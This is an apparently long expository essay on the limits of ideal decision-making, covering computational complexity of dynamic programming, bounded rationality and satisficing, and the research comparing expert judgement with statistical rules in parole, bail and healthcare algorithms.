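A workshop with one machine has two states, because the machine is either worn or not. If the workshop has ten machines and a single mechanic, who can repair only one at a time, the owner can't decide about each machine separately, because repairing one delays the others. She has to keep track of which machines are worn, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. With 50 machines there are over a million billion, and with 300 there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. A quantum computer would not remove the problem, because it can at best reduce the number of look-ups to about the square root, which here is still over 10⁴⁵. If the machines are identical, the owner can just count the worn ones, which gives only 301 states, but she has to know enough about the problem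 to see that a count is sufficient.

If wear is a continuous measurement, such as the thickness of a bearing, even one machine has infinitely many states, and a computer can usually only approximate their values. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, worked out how much effort this takes in the worst case. They imagined a computer that can ask for the reward and the transition probability at any point, one point per question. To get every value right to within ε, the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to

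[1 ÷ ((1 − γ)² ε)]^(2n + m),

where n is the number of measurements that describe the state, m is the number that describe the action, and γ is the discount factor. The exponent contains 2n because each question has to specify both the present state and the next one. With one measurement for the state and one for the action, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of questions by 8. With ten for the state and five for the action, it multiplies it by over 33 million.

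The proof shows that any method that makes too few queries must sometimes fail. Such a method leaves most combinations of state, action and next state unexamined, and changing the probabilities slightly there can shift the true values by more than twice the permitted error. The method gets the same answers in both versions of the problem, so it returns the same values, which must fall outside the permitted error for at least one version. Even a computer that could do any sum instantly would still need to make enough queries, and somebody would have to know the answers to them.

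The bound applies only to computing values. Chow and Tsitsiklis originally said that finding a nearly optimal policy must be just as hard, and Rust describes their result that way. But Chow and Tsitsiklis (2007), in *Errata “The Complexity of Dynamic Programming”*, conceded that their short argument did not prove this, though they thought it was most likely true. The difference could matter, because in the workshop with one machine, the choices were correct long before the values were accurate.

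In 1997 Rust showed how to avoid the curse of dimensionality for some problems with a finite number of possible actions. His method runs value iteration only on a random sample of states, then uses their values to estimate the value of any other state. The computation needed for an expected error of at most ε grows no faster than (d ÷ ε)⁴, where d is the number of variables in the state. Going from ten to twenty variables multiplies this limit by 16, whereas a grid with ten points per variable would grow from 10 billion points to 100 billion billion.

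Bray (2022), in *A Comment on “Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality”*, proved that this works only for a narrow class of problems. A random sample can miss the few next states that matter, a problem Rust himself had compared to looking for a needle in a haystack. The method avoids this only if nearly all the variables are drawn afresh each period, independently of the past. The number that can depend on the past grows only with the logarithm of d. If ten variables out of a thousand could depend on it, only about twenty out of a million could. Bray (2021), in *Rust’s Algorithm Under a General Sampling Density*, adds that drawing the states from a different distribution does not remove this limit. In a workshop, each machine's wear next week depends on its wear this week, so the owner of 300 machines could not rely on Rust's method.

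The curse of dimensionality does not refute the third premise, though, because each of these problems can be solved to any accuracy short of perfection with a finite amount of work, and the premise assumes a computer big enough to do it.

### Problems that no program can solve

When there are finitely many states and the decider can see the current one, the computation needed to find the best policy grows only as a fixed power of the number of states. Paul Tseng's method in *Solving h horizon stationary markov decision problems in time proportional to log h* (1990) takes time proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so a factor of 0.99 takes about ten times as long as 0.9. If the problem lasts for a set number of periods, the time grows only with the logarithm of that number.

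Now suppose the owner can't see whether her machine is worn and can only listen to it. A worn machine rattles in 80 per cent of periods and an unworn one in 20 per cent. If she starts with even odds, a rattle raises her probability that the machine is worn to 80 per cent, and a quiet period then brings it back to 50 per cent (ignoring any wear in between). Bellman's equation still holds if we treat her probability as the state. But over 20 periods there are more than a million possible sequences of rattles and silences, and her plan has to cover them all.

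Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that problems like this, with hidden states and a limited number of steps, are PSPACE-complete. This means they are among the hardest problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that the time needed grows much faster than the memory, but nobody has proved it. If two mechanics each listen to a different machine and can't talk to each other, the problem is harder still, and there is a proof that no fast method exists.

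All these problems have a last step, and without one even an enormous computer may not be enough. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no program can correctly determine, for every problem with hidden states, whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. This is undecidable, like the question of whether a given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing studied in 1936. There is no limit on how long a successful plan might have to be, so a search that has found none might still find one later. In general, a program can't even compute an approximately correct answer.

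Discounting makes this much less serious, because distant rewards count for very little. In the workshop, no period earns more than 10, so with a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the 88th period is worth less than 0.01 in total today. A computer can find the best plan for 88 periods, and the owner loses less than 0.01 by following it and running the machine from then on. Madani and colleagues showed that some exact questions remain undecidable even with discounting, such as whether any policy is worth strictly more than a given amount. But a computer can get within a millionth of a penny of the best value, which is close enough for any practical purpose.

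AIXI is much further out of reach. To make a prediction, it has to identify which programs would reproduce everything it has observed so far. Some programs run forever without producing the next observation, and Turing's result implies that no general method can identify them all. When a program can't calculate a quantity outright, it can sometimes keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has made its last revision. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that even this is impossible for AIXI, but possible for a version that comes within a small margin of the highest expected reward.

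Someone using that version would need a computer that ran forever, and today's recommendation might change tomorrow. At some point she would have to act, with only an opinion about whether the current recommendation was final. To remove that opinion, a defender of the reduction claim has to assume a machine that can tell whether any program will ever stop. Mathematicians can reason about such a machine, but nobody knows how to build one, and it is a much stronger assumption than a fast computer.

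Some problems have no best policy, so even that machine couldn't find one. The philosopher John Pollock described a wine that improves every year. Suppose its owner will live forever and doesn't mind waiting. Whichever year she opens it, the next year would be better, but if she always waits, she never drinks it. She has to settle for a year that is good enough, and she can't pick that year by maximising.

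### Deciding how long to think

Simon thought that people settle for "good enough" in ordinary decisions too, because they can't calculate what is best. He called this satisficing. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he gave the example of someone selling a house, who sets an acceptable price and takes an offer that reaches it. She raises that price if good offers come easily and lowers it if they don't.

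Satisficing can save a great deal of work. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, simulated a choice among a million policies whose values were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. Being certain of finding the best requires checking all million. But someone who checks them in random order until she finds one in the top 1 per cent needs only about 100 checks on average, and the policy she finds is worth at least 98 per cent of the maximum. With a billion policies, she would still need only about 100. The method depends on good options being reasonably common, so it would not help with a safe that opens to only one combination.

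The statistician I. J. Good suggested another approach in *Rational Decisions* (1952): treat the cost of thinking like any other cost. Suppose the workshop's owner has a worn machine and would otherwise toss a coin to decide whether to repair worn machines always or never. The two policies are worth 43.10 and 40, so tossing the coin costs her 1.55 on average compared with knowing which is better. By Good's rule, she should work out the answer only if doing so costs less than 1.55. But we know that figure only because we have already solved the problem. The owner would have to estimate it, and a good estimate also takes thought.

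Ortega and colleagues describe this difficulty in general terms. Suppose a decider subtracts from each policy's value a penalty for the computation needed to evaluate it, then looks for the policy with the highest net value. This is another optimisation problem, usually a harder one, and solving it also takes computation. Subtracting a penalty for that computation creates a third problem, and so on without end. They instead model a decider who works on the original problem until she is interrupted at an unpredictable moment and has to act on the best answer she has so far. To an observer, she may seem to have weighed the benefits of thinking against the computation it takes, but she never did that calculation.

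Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoided the regress by considering the designer of a machine instead of the machine. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), an agent is bounded optimal if its program does at least as well in its environment as any other program the same hardware could run. The program doesn't have to work out how long to think, because the designer has chosen it for the results it gets. Their example is a machine that sorts post. Suppose a letter arrives every two seconds. A program that takes one second per letter and reads 90 per cent of addresses correctly will sort more letters correctly than one that takes three seconds and reads 99 per cent correctly, because the slower program has time for only two letters in three.

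Bounded optimality supports the reduction claim in one respect, because even a very limited machine has a best way to decide once someone specifies the hardware, the environment and the goal. A designer with unlimited computation could find it by testing every program that fits in the machine's memory. If she does not know which environment the machine will face, she needs a prior over environments. She also needs a way to score the results, so bounded optimality still requires the same opinions of fact and value.

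### Charging for computation

With limited computing power, people also need opinions about questions that a longer calculation would settle. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes someone who has to say whether a number is prime without using a computer. A correct answer earns $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing earns $1. If half of the numbers are prime, a guess earns nothing on average, so passing is slightly better. A quick test that is right 90 per cent of the time earns $800 on average, before any deduction for the effort of doing it. The paper treats the decision as a choice among programs, including programs that give up, and deducts an amount from each program's payoff for the computation it uses.

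Always answering "not prime" requires no thought and can also do well. If someone draws the numbers at random from those below 2⁴⁰, only about one in 27 is prime, so this policy would earn about $925 on average.

Whether a number is prime follows from arithmetic, so standard decision theory doesn't allow a rational person to be unsure about it. To represent the uncertainty of a person with limited computation, Halpern and colleagues include "impossible" states, such as one in which a composite number is prime. Unlimited computation would remove this kind of opinion without any new evidence about the world.

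Their approach also explains why people pay for information that the standard theory treats as worthless. Suppose a safe contains a number between 1 and 1,000, and learning the number is worth a million dollars. The safe's combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits doesn't change anyone's probabilities for the number inside, so by the usual definition those digits have no value. But at one attempt per second, they reduce the time needed to try every combination from about 35,000 years to 12 days.

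The effort of taking in evidence can also prevent people from agreeing. Suppose each report on a yes-or-no question is right 70 per cent of the time, a correct final judgement is worth 1, and reading a report takes 0.02 off that value. Someone who goes by the majority of five reports will be right about 84 per cent of the time. Reading seven would raise this to 87 per cent, but the gain is less than the 0.04 lost by reading two more. If she has to fix the number in advance, five is best, and she won't read later reports even if a hundred of them point the other way. Halpern and colleagues suggest this is why first impressions carry so much weight. In their account, two people with slightly different initial opinions can also be given the same evidence and end up on opposite sides, because one becomes confident enough to stop reading before the evidence starts to favour the other view. The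 open-minded and sceptical doctors came to agree partly because both took account of all 400 patients.

The model shows that a sensible person might behave like this, but not that people do so for this reason. One way to test the reason is to change how much time or effort thinking takes and see whether people's behaviour changes. This is part of resource-rational analysis, in which psychologists work out how a mind would make the best use of limited time and computing power and compare the result with what people do.

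Falk Lieder and colleagues tested the idea in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018). When people estimate a quantity by starting from an initial figure, or anchor, they tend to stay too close to it. The researchers varied the penalties for time and for errors separately, and let people spend as long as they liked on each estimate. People moved less far from the anchor when the penalty for time was high and further when the penalty for errors was high, whether they came up with the anchor themselves or the researchers supplied it. The results support the theory's main prediction, but they are weaker evidence that people balance time against accuracy in the best possible way, since almost anyone would hurry more when the penalty for time is higher.

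### Bellman's equation with limited thought

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, built limited thinking into Bellman's equation itself. Leaving out the discount factor, their version is

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ Q(x | s) exp( β [ R(x | s) + V(s′) ] ),

where x is a possible next step, R is its reward and s′ is the situation it leads to. Q(x | s) is the probability of that step before any thinking. The number β measures how much thought goes into the choice.

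As β becomes very large, the right-hand side approaches the highest of the values in square brackets, as in Bellman's equation. As β approaches zero, it approaches their average, which is correct for a step that depends on chance. As β becomes very large and negative, it approaches the lowest value, which a decider should expect when a perfect opponent makes the choice. Bellman's equation is therefore the special case in which β is infinite for the decider's own steps and zero for chance.

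Suppose the owner of a worn machine is equally likely to run it or repair it before she thinks about it. If she follows the best policy afterwards, repairing is worth 43.10 and running is worth 42.79. The formula then gives these results for her present choice:

| β | Probability of repairing | Value of the worn state |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 0.50 | 42.95 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 42.96 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 43.04 |
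| Infinite | 1.00 | 43.10 |

The value is slightly lower than the average result of her choice because the formula subtracts a penalty for the thinking that moves her away from even odds. The two actions are nearly equal in value, so she needs a lot of thought to choose the better one reliably. If repairing were better by 10, she would choose it almost every time even with β at 1.

Ortega and Braun interpret β as the number of options a decider samples before choosing the best of them. They prove that the two descriptions agree when β is large, but then both almost always lead to the best option. The interpretation is therefore less secure for someone who considers only two or three options. The equation also doesn't determine how large β should be. If the owner tries to choose the best β by weighing the benefits of thinking against the time and computation it takes, the regress starts again.

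In many cases she wouldn't lose much by choosing β badly, because the first few samples bring most of the benefit. Edward Vul and colleagues made this argument in *One and Done?* (2014). Suppose someone has to choose between two answers, and the probability that the first is correct is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She doesn't know this probability, but each sample from her memory favours the first answer with that probability. She will be right 67 per cent of the time if she goes with one sample, 70 per cent if she goes with the majority of three, and 75 per cent if she can take unlimited samples.

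### Is it always better to be closer to the ideal?

In the computer game *Slay the Spire*, players build a deck of cards and use it in a series of fights. David MacIver writes in *Decisions depend on the decision maker* that he usually takes a card called Melter early in the game, though better players rarely do. He is bad at one of the later fights, where he regularly loses 30 to 40 health points, and Melter is especially useful there. He thinks both he and the better players are making the right choice.

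MacIver then imagines an oracle that tells him the optimal move, but only once or a few times in each game. That move is optimal for a player who will also make every later move perfectly. If MacIver follows the advice and leaves Melter behind, he might die in a fight that a perfect player would have won. In terms of Bellman's equation, the oracle judges each card by the value of the next state under the best policy, but MacIver needs that state's value under the policy he will actually follow.

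The reduction claim can still hold in this example, because MacIver's mistakes are facts too, and a computer with an accurate model of how he plays could find the best move for him. But this reply is less convincing when people could avoid their mistakes by trying harder. In an example that the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published in 1986, someone invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. The best result would be for him to accept and write the review on time, which he is able to do. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, and no review is worse than one by someone less qualified. Some philosophers say he should decline, because of what he would do after accepting. Others say he should accept, because he could then write the review. They can agree about how he will behave and still disagree about whether he should treat his own delay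 as a fixed fact.

Thinking further ahead can also make a choice worse, even though it imitates perfect play more closely. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Dana Nau showed that in some games, a program that searches more moves ahead chooses less reliably, because errors in its estimates of distant positions grow as it works back to the present. In chess, however, deeper search generally makes programs stronger.

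If a decider's estimate of every state's value is within ε of the truth, always choosing the action that looks best loses at most 2γε ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9 and errors of up to 0.01, the loss is at most 0.18. With errors of up to 1, the loss could be as high as 18, which is over a third of the value of a worn machine, and a simple rule that suits the decider's limits might be safer.

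Savage recognised a related limit in his own theory. He compared the theory to the proverb "look before you leap", and thought it would be ridiculous to take this advice to its extreme. A person would have to choose one plan for her whole life, covering everything that might happen, when nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. He therefore meant the theory to apply to "small worlds", which leave out most of what might matter. In his example, someone making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. This small world has only two states, one where the sixth egg is good and one where it is rotten.

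How much a decision-maker leaves out can affect the decision, as it did for the household that first considered only one winter with its worn boiler. Savage said he could not give rules for choosing a small world, and that the choice may depend on judgement and experience. With unlimited computation, chess would no longer need simplifying, because its rules already define every possible position. Somebody planning a picnic in full would still have to think of everything that could affect it and give each possibility a probability. AIXI doesn't need such a list, but it needs a prior and a machine that nobody can build.

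An ideal that nobody can reach may still be useful as a benchmark. The exact answer from Dantzig's method was needed to show how good Stigler's diet was. Sometimes we can even measure the distance to the optimum without finding it. Companies that plan delivery routes often can't find the shortest one, but they can calculate a length that no route can beat, and stop searching once their own route is within 1 per cent of it. The workshop can use the largest violation of Bellman's equation in the same way. No program can do this for AIXI in general, because it would have to calculate how well AIXI would have done.

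## What happens when institutions replace expert opinion with statistical rules?

Savage left the choice of what a small world should contain to judgement and experience. Parole boards, hospitals and universities also rely on people's judgement and experience. For about a century, researchers have compared those people's predictions with formulas simple enough to work out by hand, and the formulas have usually done at least as well.

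### Experts against arithmetic

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess looked for facts that predicted whether Illinois prisoners would offend again after release on parole. He chose 21, such as the type of offence and whether the man had held a job, and gave each man a point for every fact in his favour. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

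Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that Burgess compared this method with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. When they predicted that a man would keep to his parole, the first was right 85 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent. When they predicted a violation, the first was right 30 per cent of the time and the second 51 per cent. Burgess's rule, which predicted success for anyone with at least ten points, was right 86 per cent of the time on successes and 51 per cent on violations. It therefore beat the first psychiatrist by one point on successes and only matched the second on violations. But the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain" in difficult cases, while the rule had to classify everybody.

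The psychologist Paul Meehl collected comparisons like this in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, he reviewed twenty forecasting studies, on subjects including academic performance and parole. He considered only predictions with a short list of possible outcomes, where the expert and the formula had the same information. He found that in these cases the formula was seldom worse and often much better. Meehl thought clinicians' expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, but many clinicians were furious, and some took him to be saying that nobody needed them.

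Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, found that even a crude formula could predict better than people. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he reported a study in which students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades from ten facts about each. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. Formulas that imitated the individual judges reached 0.50, because they applied each judge's habits consistently. Formulas with random weights did as well, at 0.51, as long as each fact counted in the right direction. Giving every fact the same weight raised the correlation to 0.60.

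Equal weights work because formulas with different weights tend to rank people in much the same order. Suppose test results should count twice as much as past grades, with both measured on the same scale. A formula that counts them equally still has a correlation of 0.95 with the correctly weighted one if the two measures are unrelated, and 0.98 if their correlation is 0.5. Someone still has to know which facts to include and whether each one raises or lowers the score, and Dawes left that to the experts.

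In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. By Recht's count, the formula was ahead by at least five percentage points in 46 per cent of the comparisons, and the two were within about five points of each other in 48 per cent. Experts were clearly better in under 6 per cent. Experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl attributed the exceptions to chance and to experts who had more information than the formula. A second review, by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), covered 48 predictions, of which 52 per cent favoured the formula and 10 per cent the expert.

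Newer statistical methods don't always predict better than experts. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, therapists predicted which of their patients would stop injuring themselves. The therapists were right 63 per cent of the time and a machine-learning model 67 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Adding the therapists' predictions to the model did not improve it. The study found no sign that therapists were more accurate when they felt more confident, or that they improved with practice.

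### Why the formula tends to win

Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks Meehl's conditions nearly guarantee the result Meehl found. Suppose that 70 per cent of the men with a certain parole record stay out of trouble. If the record is all anyone knows, nobody can tell these men apart, so the best method is to predict success for all of them and be right 70 per cent of the time. A psychiatrist who labels a tenth of them bad risks will be right only about 66 per cent of the time (0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30), because his choices are unrelated to the outcome.

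The same reasoning applies to any way of scoring predictions. Let q be the share of people with a given record who succeed, p the prediction for them, and S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) the penalties for that prediction after a success and a failure. The average penalty for the group is

q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0).

The best forecast, p, depends only on the scoring rule and on q, the rate at which the event happens. A common rule, the Brier score, penalises a forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When q is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.21, and a forecast of 0.9 has an average penalty of 0.25. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" to mean that once people agree to judge predictions by an average score, the score determines the best prediction, and counting past cases is the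 natural way to find it.

This argument explains a lot, but it describes the best rule for someone who already knows q, whereas a real formula relies on past rates. If the men's success rate had fallen from 70 to 40 per cent since Burgess drew up his table, predicting success for all of them would be wrong more often than right. Recht says technology companies constantly retrain their systems for this reason, while medical risk scores can stay the same for decades even though they become unreliable within years. The studies are still informative because they show that old rates were good enough in a wide range of cases, which arithmetic alone could not have established.

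An expert may also notice something the formula doesn't include. In Meehl's example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table. Meehl proposed recording how often experts are right when they overrule a formula for such a reason. Suppose a formula is right about 80 people in 100. An expert who overrules it in ten cases at random will typically spoil eight correct answers and correct two wrong ones, leaving 74 right. Overruling helps only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert picks.

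Better predictions don't necessarily mean better decisions. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) points out that the medical studies compared predictions of whether a patient was ill, which reveals little about whether doctors or statistical rules were better at judging the probability of illness. A doctor may predict illness both for a patient with a 55 per cent chance of it and for one with a 95 per cent chance, but recommend a dangerous operation only for the second. The paper concludes that the research does not show that doctors should have to follow standard guidelines.

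### Bail in New York

After an arrest in New York City, a judge often has to decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. State law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied about 758,000 of these decisions from 2008 to 2013. Judges released 74 per cent of the defendants, and about 15 per cent of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict missed court dates from each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

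Judges released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court. In a simulation, the algorithm jailed as many people as the judges did but chose them by predicted risk, which reduced missed court dates by almost 25 per cent. Alternatively, it could jail 42 per cent fewer people with no increase in missed dates.

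The algorithm would release some defendants whom the judges jailed. Nobody knows what they would have done if released, which is the same identification problem as with the untreated patients. These figures come from a simulation that assumes they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. But if judges jailed them for a good reason that isn't in the records, such as a threat to run away, they would have missed court more often than the simulation assumes.

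Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges, to whom the court assigned cases more or less by chance. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100, and a stricter judge releases 80 out of a similar 100, of whom 15 miss court. Now suppose the algorithm jails the ten it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90. All 90 were actually released, so we know which of them missed court. If 18 did, and the algorithm's ten include six of them, 12 missed dates remain, three fewer than under the stricter judge. In the real data too, the algorithm chose which additional defendants to jail better than the stricter judges did. This comparison can't show how defendants jailed even by the lenient judges would have behaved if released, so the figure of 42 per cent is less certain than the finding that judges ranked defendants badly.

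The judges may also have had goals other than getting defendants to court. A judge who mainly fears violence might release a shoplifter who will probably miss court and jail a man who is certain to appear but might attack his wife. The researchers therefore checked other outcomes and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime they measured, including violent crime. When they required it to release all racial groups at the same rate, missed court dates still fell by about 23 per cent. These results make it much less likely that the judges were accepting more missed court dates to reduce crime or release racial groups at equal rates.

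Other goals are harder to check. A judge might release a risky defendant because he has a job and two children, and the data don't record how jail would affect them. Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang found in 2018 that jailing people before trial makes them more likely to plead guilty and less likely to have a formal job afterwards. An algorithm that counts only missed court dates leaves out both effects. It also chooses only between jail and release, which excludes options such as text-message reminders, which cost far less than a night in jail. Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah found in 2020 that these reminders cut missed court dates by about a fifth among people in New York with summonses for minor offences.

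### A health programme that predicted cost

Many American hospitals offer extra help, such as more nursing time and easier appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. Some chose these patients using ImpactPro, an algorithm from the health company Optum that predicted the cost of each patient's care over the following year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, examined the algorithm's scores for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one hospital.

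*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that the algorithm predicted cost equally accurately for Black and white patients. But at the score for automatic enrolment in the programme, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Hospitals and insurers had been spending about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. The algorithm correctly predicted that spending on Black patients would remain lower, and low predicted spending was used in the programme as a sign of good health.

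Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those above the automatic threshold. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that this share rose to 46.5 per cent in a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups at the threshold were equally ill. Changing what the algorithm predicted had a smaller effect. The researchers trained two models on the same data, and Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses.

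The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to combine predictions of cost and health, which cut the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84 per cent. The new target also has faults, because a chronic illness appears in the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre and may not apply elsewhere.

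With more data and computing power, the original algorithm would have predicted cost more precisely but left the gap in place. Those predictions would have suited an insurer that wanted to forecast its bills. Predicting cost was a mistake only because the people who set up the programme intended it to help the sickest people.

### The case against predicting individuals

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examine ImpactPro and seven other systems in detail in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They chose the eight from 47 examples they found in 387 reports, articles and web pages. They call a system "predictive optimization" if it uses machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then makes a decision about that person based on the prediction. They say these systems appeal to officials by seeming to take the politics out of making policy. In that respect, the systems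 apply the reduction claim on a small scale.

Their first objection is that a prediction doesn't show what to do. Suppose a college can give extra tutoring to one of two students. The first has an 80 per cent chance of dropping out because her family is moving to another city, and tutoring would make no difference. The second has a 50 per cent chance, which tutoring would reduce to 20 per cent. An algorithm that ranks students by risk picks the first. Bellman's equation would pick the second, because it uses the probabilities that follow from each available action, whereas a risk score gives only one probability for each student.

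Kleinberg and others argued in 2015 that many policy problems need only a prediction. For example, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella has to know whether it will rain, and taking the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues say they found no real case like this. Bail comes closer than they allow, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so the main unknown is what he would do if released. But if the judge sets an amount of bail instead, that decision may affect what the defendant does. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that a higher amount can make a person more likely to offend again. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) also criticises the focus on isolated predictions and recommends building prediction systems around the interventions they lead to.

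Predictions about people are often not very good, either. In 2017 the software company Epic released a tool to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic claimed that the tool scored 0.76 to 0.83 on a common measure of accuracy, the probability that it gives a higher risk to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5. Hundreds of hospitals used the tool before an independent study in 2021 found a score of 0.63. Wang and colleagues also cite a study of COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. COMPAS had 137 pieces of information about each defendant, but it did no better than people with little or no legal expertise, and a formula that used just two nearly matched it. The formula's result is consistent with Dawes's work, but the result for ordinary people shows that an elaborate algorithm isn't always an improvement on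 human judgement.

Another objection would remain even if the probabilities were perfect. Suppose a risk score is used on two groups of 100 people, and in each group 60 per cent of those rated "high" are arrested again, compared with 20 per cent of those rated "low". The groups differ only in how many people get each rating.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 50 | 20 |
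| Rated high and arrested again | 30 | 12 |
| Rated low | 50 | 80 |
| Rated low and arrested again | 10 | 16 |
| **Never arrested again** | **60** | **72** |
| **Of these, rated high** | **20 (33%)** | **8 (11%)** |

A person in the first group who will stay out of trouble is three times as likely to get a high rating as a similar person in the second. Mathematicians have proved that when groups have different rates of re-arrest, an imperfect score can't both give ratings that carry the same risk in each group and make this kind of mistake equally often in each. Two people can therefore accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether the score is fair. One can point out that a high rating carries the same risk for everybody, and the other that innocent people in one group suffer more from the score's mistakes. The gap also depends on arrests, which may differ from crimes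 if the police watch one group more closely.

Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify these systems before using them, instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards. The 2023 draft calls the systems "presumptively illegitimate", while the abstract of the 2024 published version says that they fail on their own terms, meaning that they don't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency they promise. The demand for evidence is reasonable, but it should apply to human decision-makers too. A judge who releases half of the riskiest defendants doesn't have to publish an error rate, and would still be making those decisions if the algorithm were banned.

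### Where Recht thinks optimisation works

Recht's book *The Irrational Decision* (March 2026) makes a broader case against handing decisions to computers, but he doesn't reject what he calls mathematical rationality. *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them* quotes him as writing that it has "sweet spots that have yielded remarkable technological advances". To be in one, a problem needs a clear, measurable and stable goal that can be written as an optimisation problem. The people affected must also accept that a mathematical answer is good enough in practice, even if it leaves some things out.

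His leading example is computer chip design. Engineers simplified the problem by building chips from standard blocks, then used a search method called simulated annealing to arrange them. The method tries small changes and sometimes accepts a worse arrangement to avoid getting stuck with the first fairly good one. Better chips made faster computers, which could then be used to design better chips. Everyone involved wanted small, fast chips, and anyone could measure their size and speed.

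Statistics is also most useful between two extremes. If a treatment cures everyone, nobody needs statistics to see it, and if the results vary wildly for unknown reasons, statistics can't help much. According to Bultheel's review (2026), Recht argues in *The Irrational Decision* that people sometimes can't agree on a single goal or can't put numbers on it, and then there is nothing to optimise. In a later essay, *The Rationality of the Language Machines*, he describes mathematical rationality as "always working to box out the unmeasurable and unquantifiable".

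Recht's paper on Meehl applies this to decisions about people. A formula can compete with a doctor only after somebody has described the patient as data and reduced the possible outcomes to a short list. That can leave out other things the doctor would have considered. People who constantly defer to formulas may also lose the skill to notice when a formula is wrong. Recht adds that the person affected by a decision cares more about its effect on them than about the average outcome.

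The last point revives an old dispute. The psychologist Gordon Allport wrote in 1942 that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, since he either will or won't. Bradford Hill, a pioneer of clinical trials, replied ten years later that if every patient were unique, doctors couldn't learn from earlier patients either. Hill seems right about prediction. A patient wants the treatment most likely to work, and the best evidence for that usually comes from other people. Recht has a stronger case about goals. One patient may prefer a shorter life without side effects, and her doctor can't learn that from an average of what other patients chose.

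### The objective behind an informal judgement

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies how people use data to make decisions, thinks critics of decision theory often overlook what they would put in its place. In an October 2025 essay, *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, she argues that anyone who calls a decision good or bad is assuming some objective. Formal analysis makes that assumption explicit, so others can challenge it.

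Bail is an example of what she means. Suppose a judge cares about only two mistakes, releasing someone who then misses court and jailing someone who would have turned up. If the first is three times as bad as the second, the judge should jail anyone whose risk of missing court is above 25 per cent. A judge who has never thought about this ratio, but jails people with a 30 per cent risk and releases those with a 20 per cent risk, acts as if the first mistake were between about 2.3 and 4 times as bad as the second. Two judges in the same building may use very different ratios without either knowing it.

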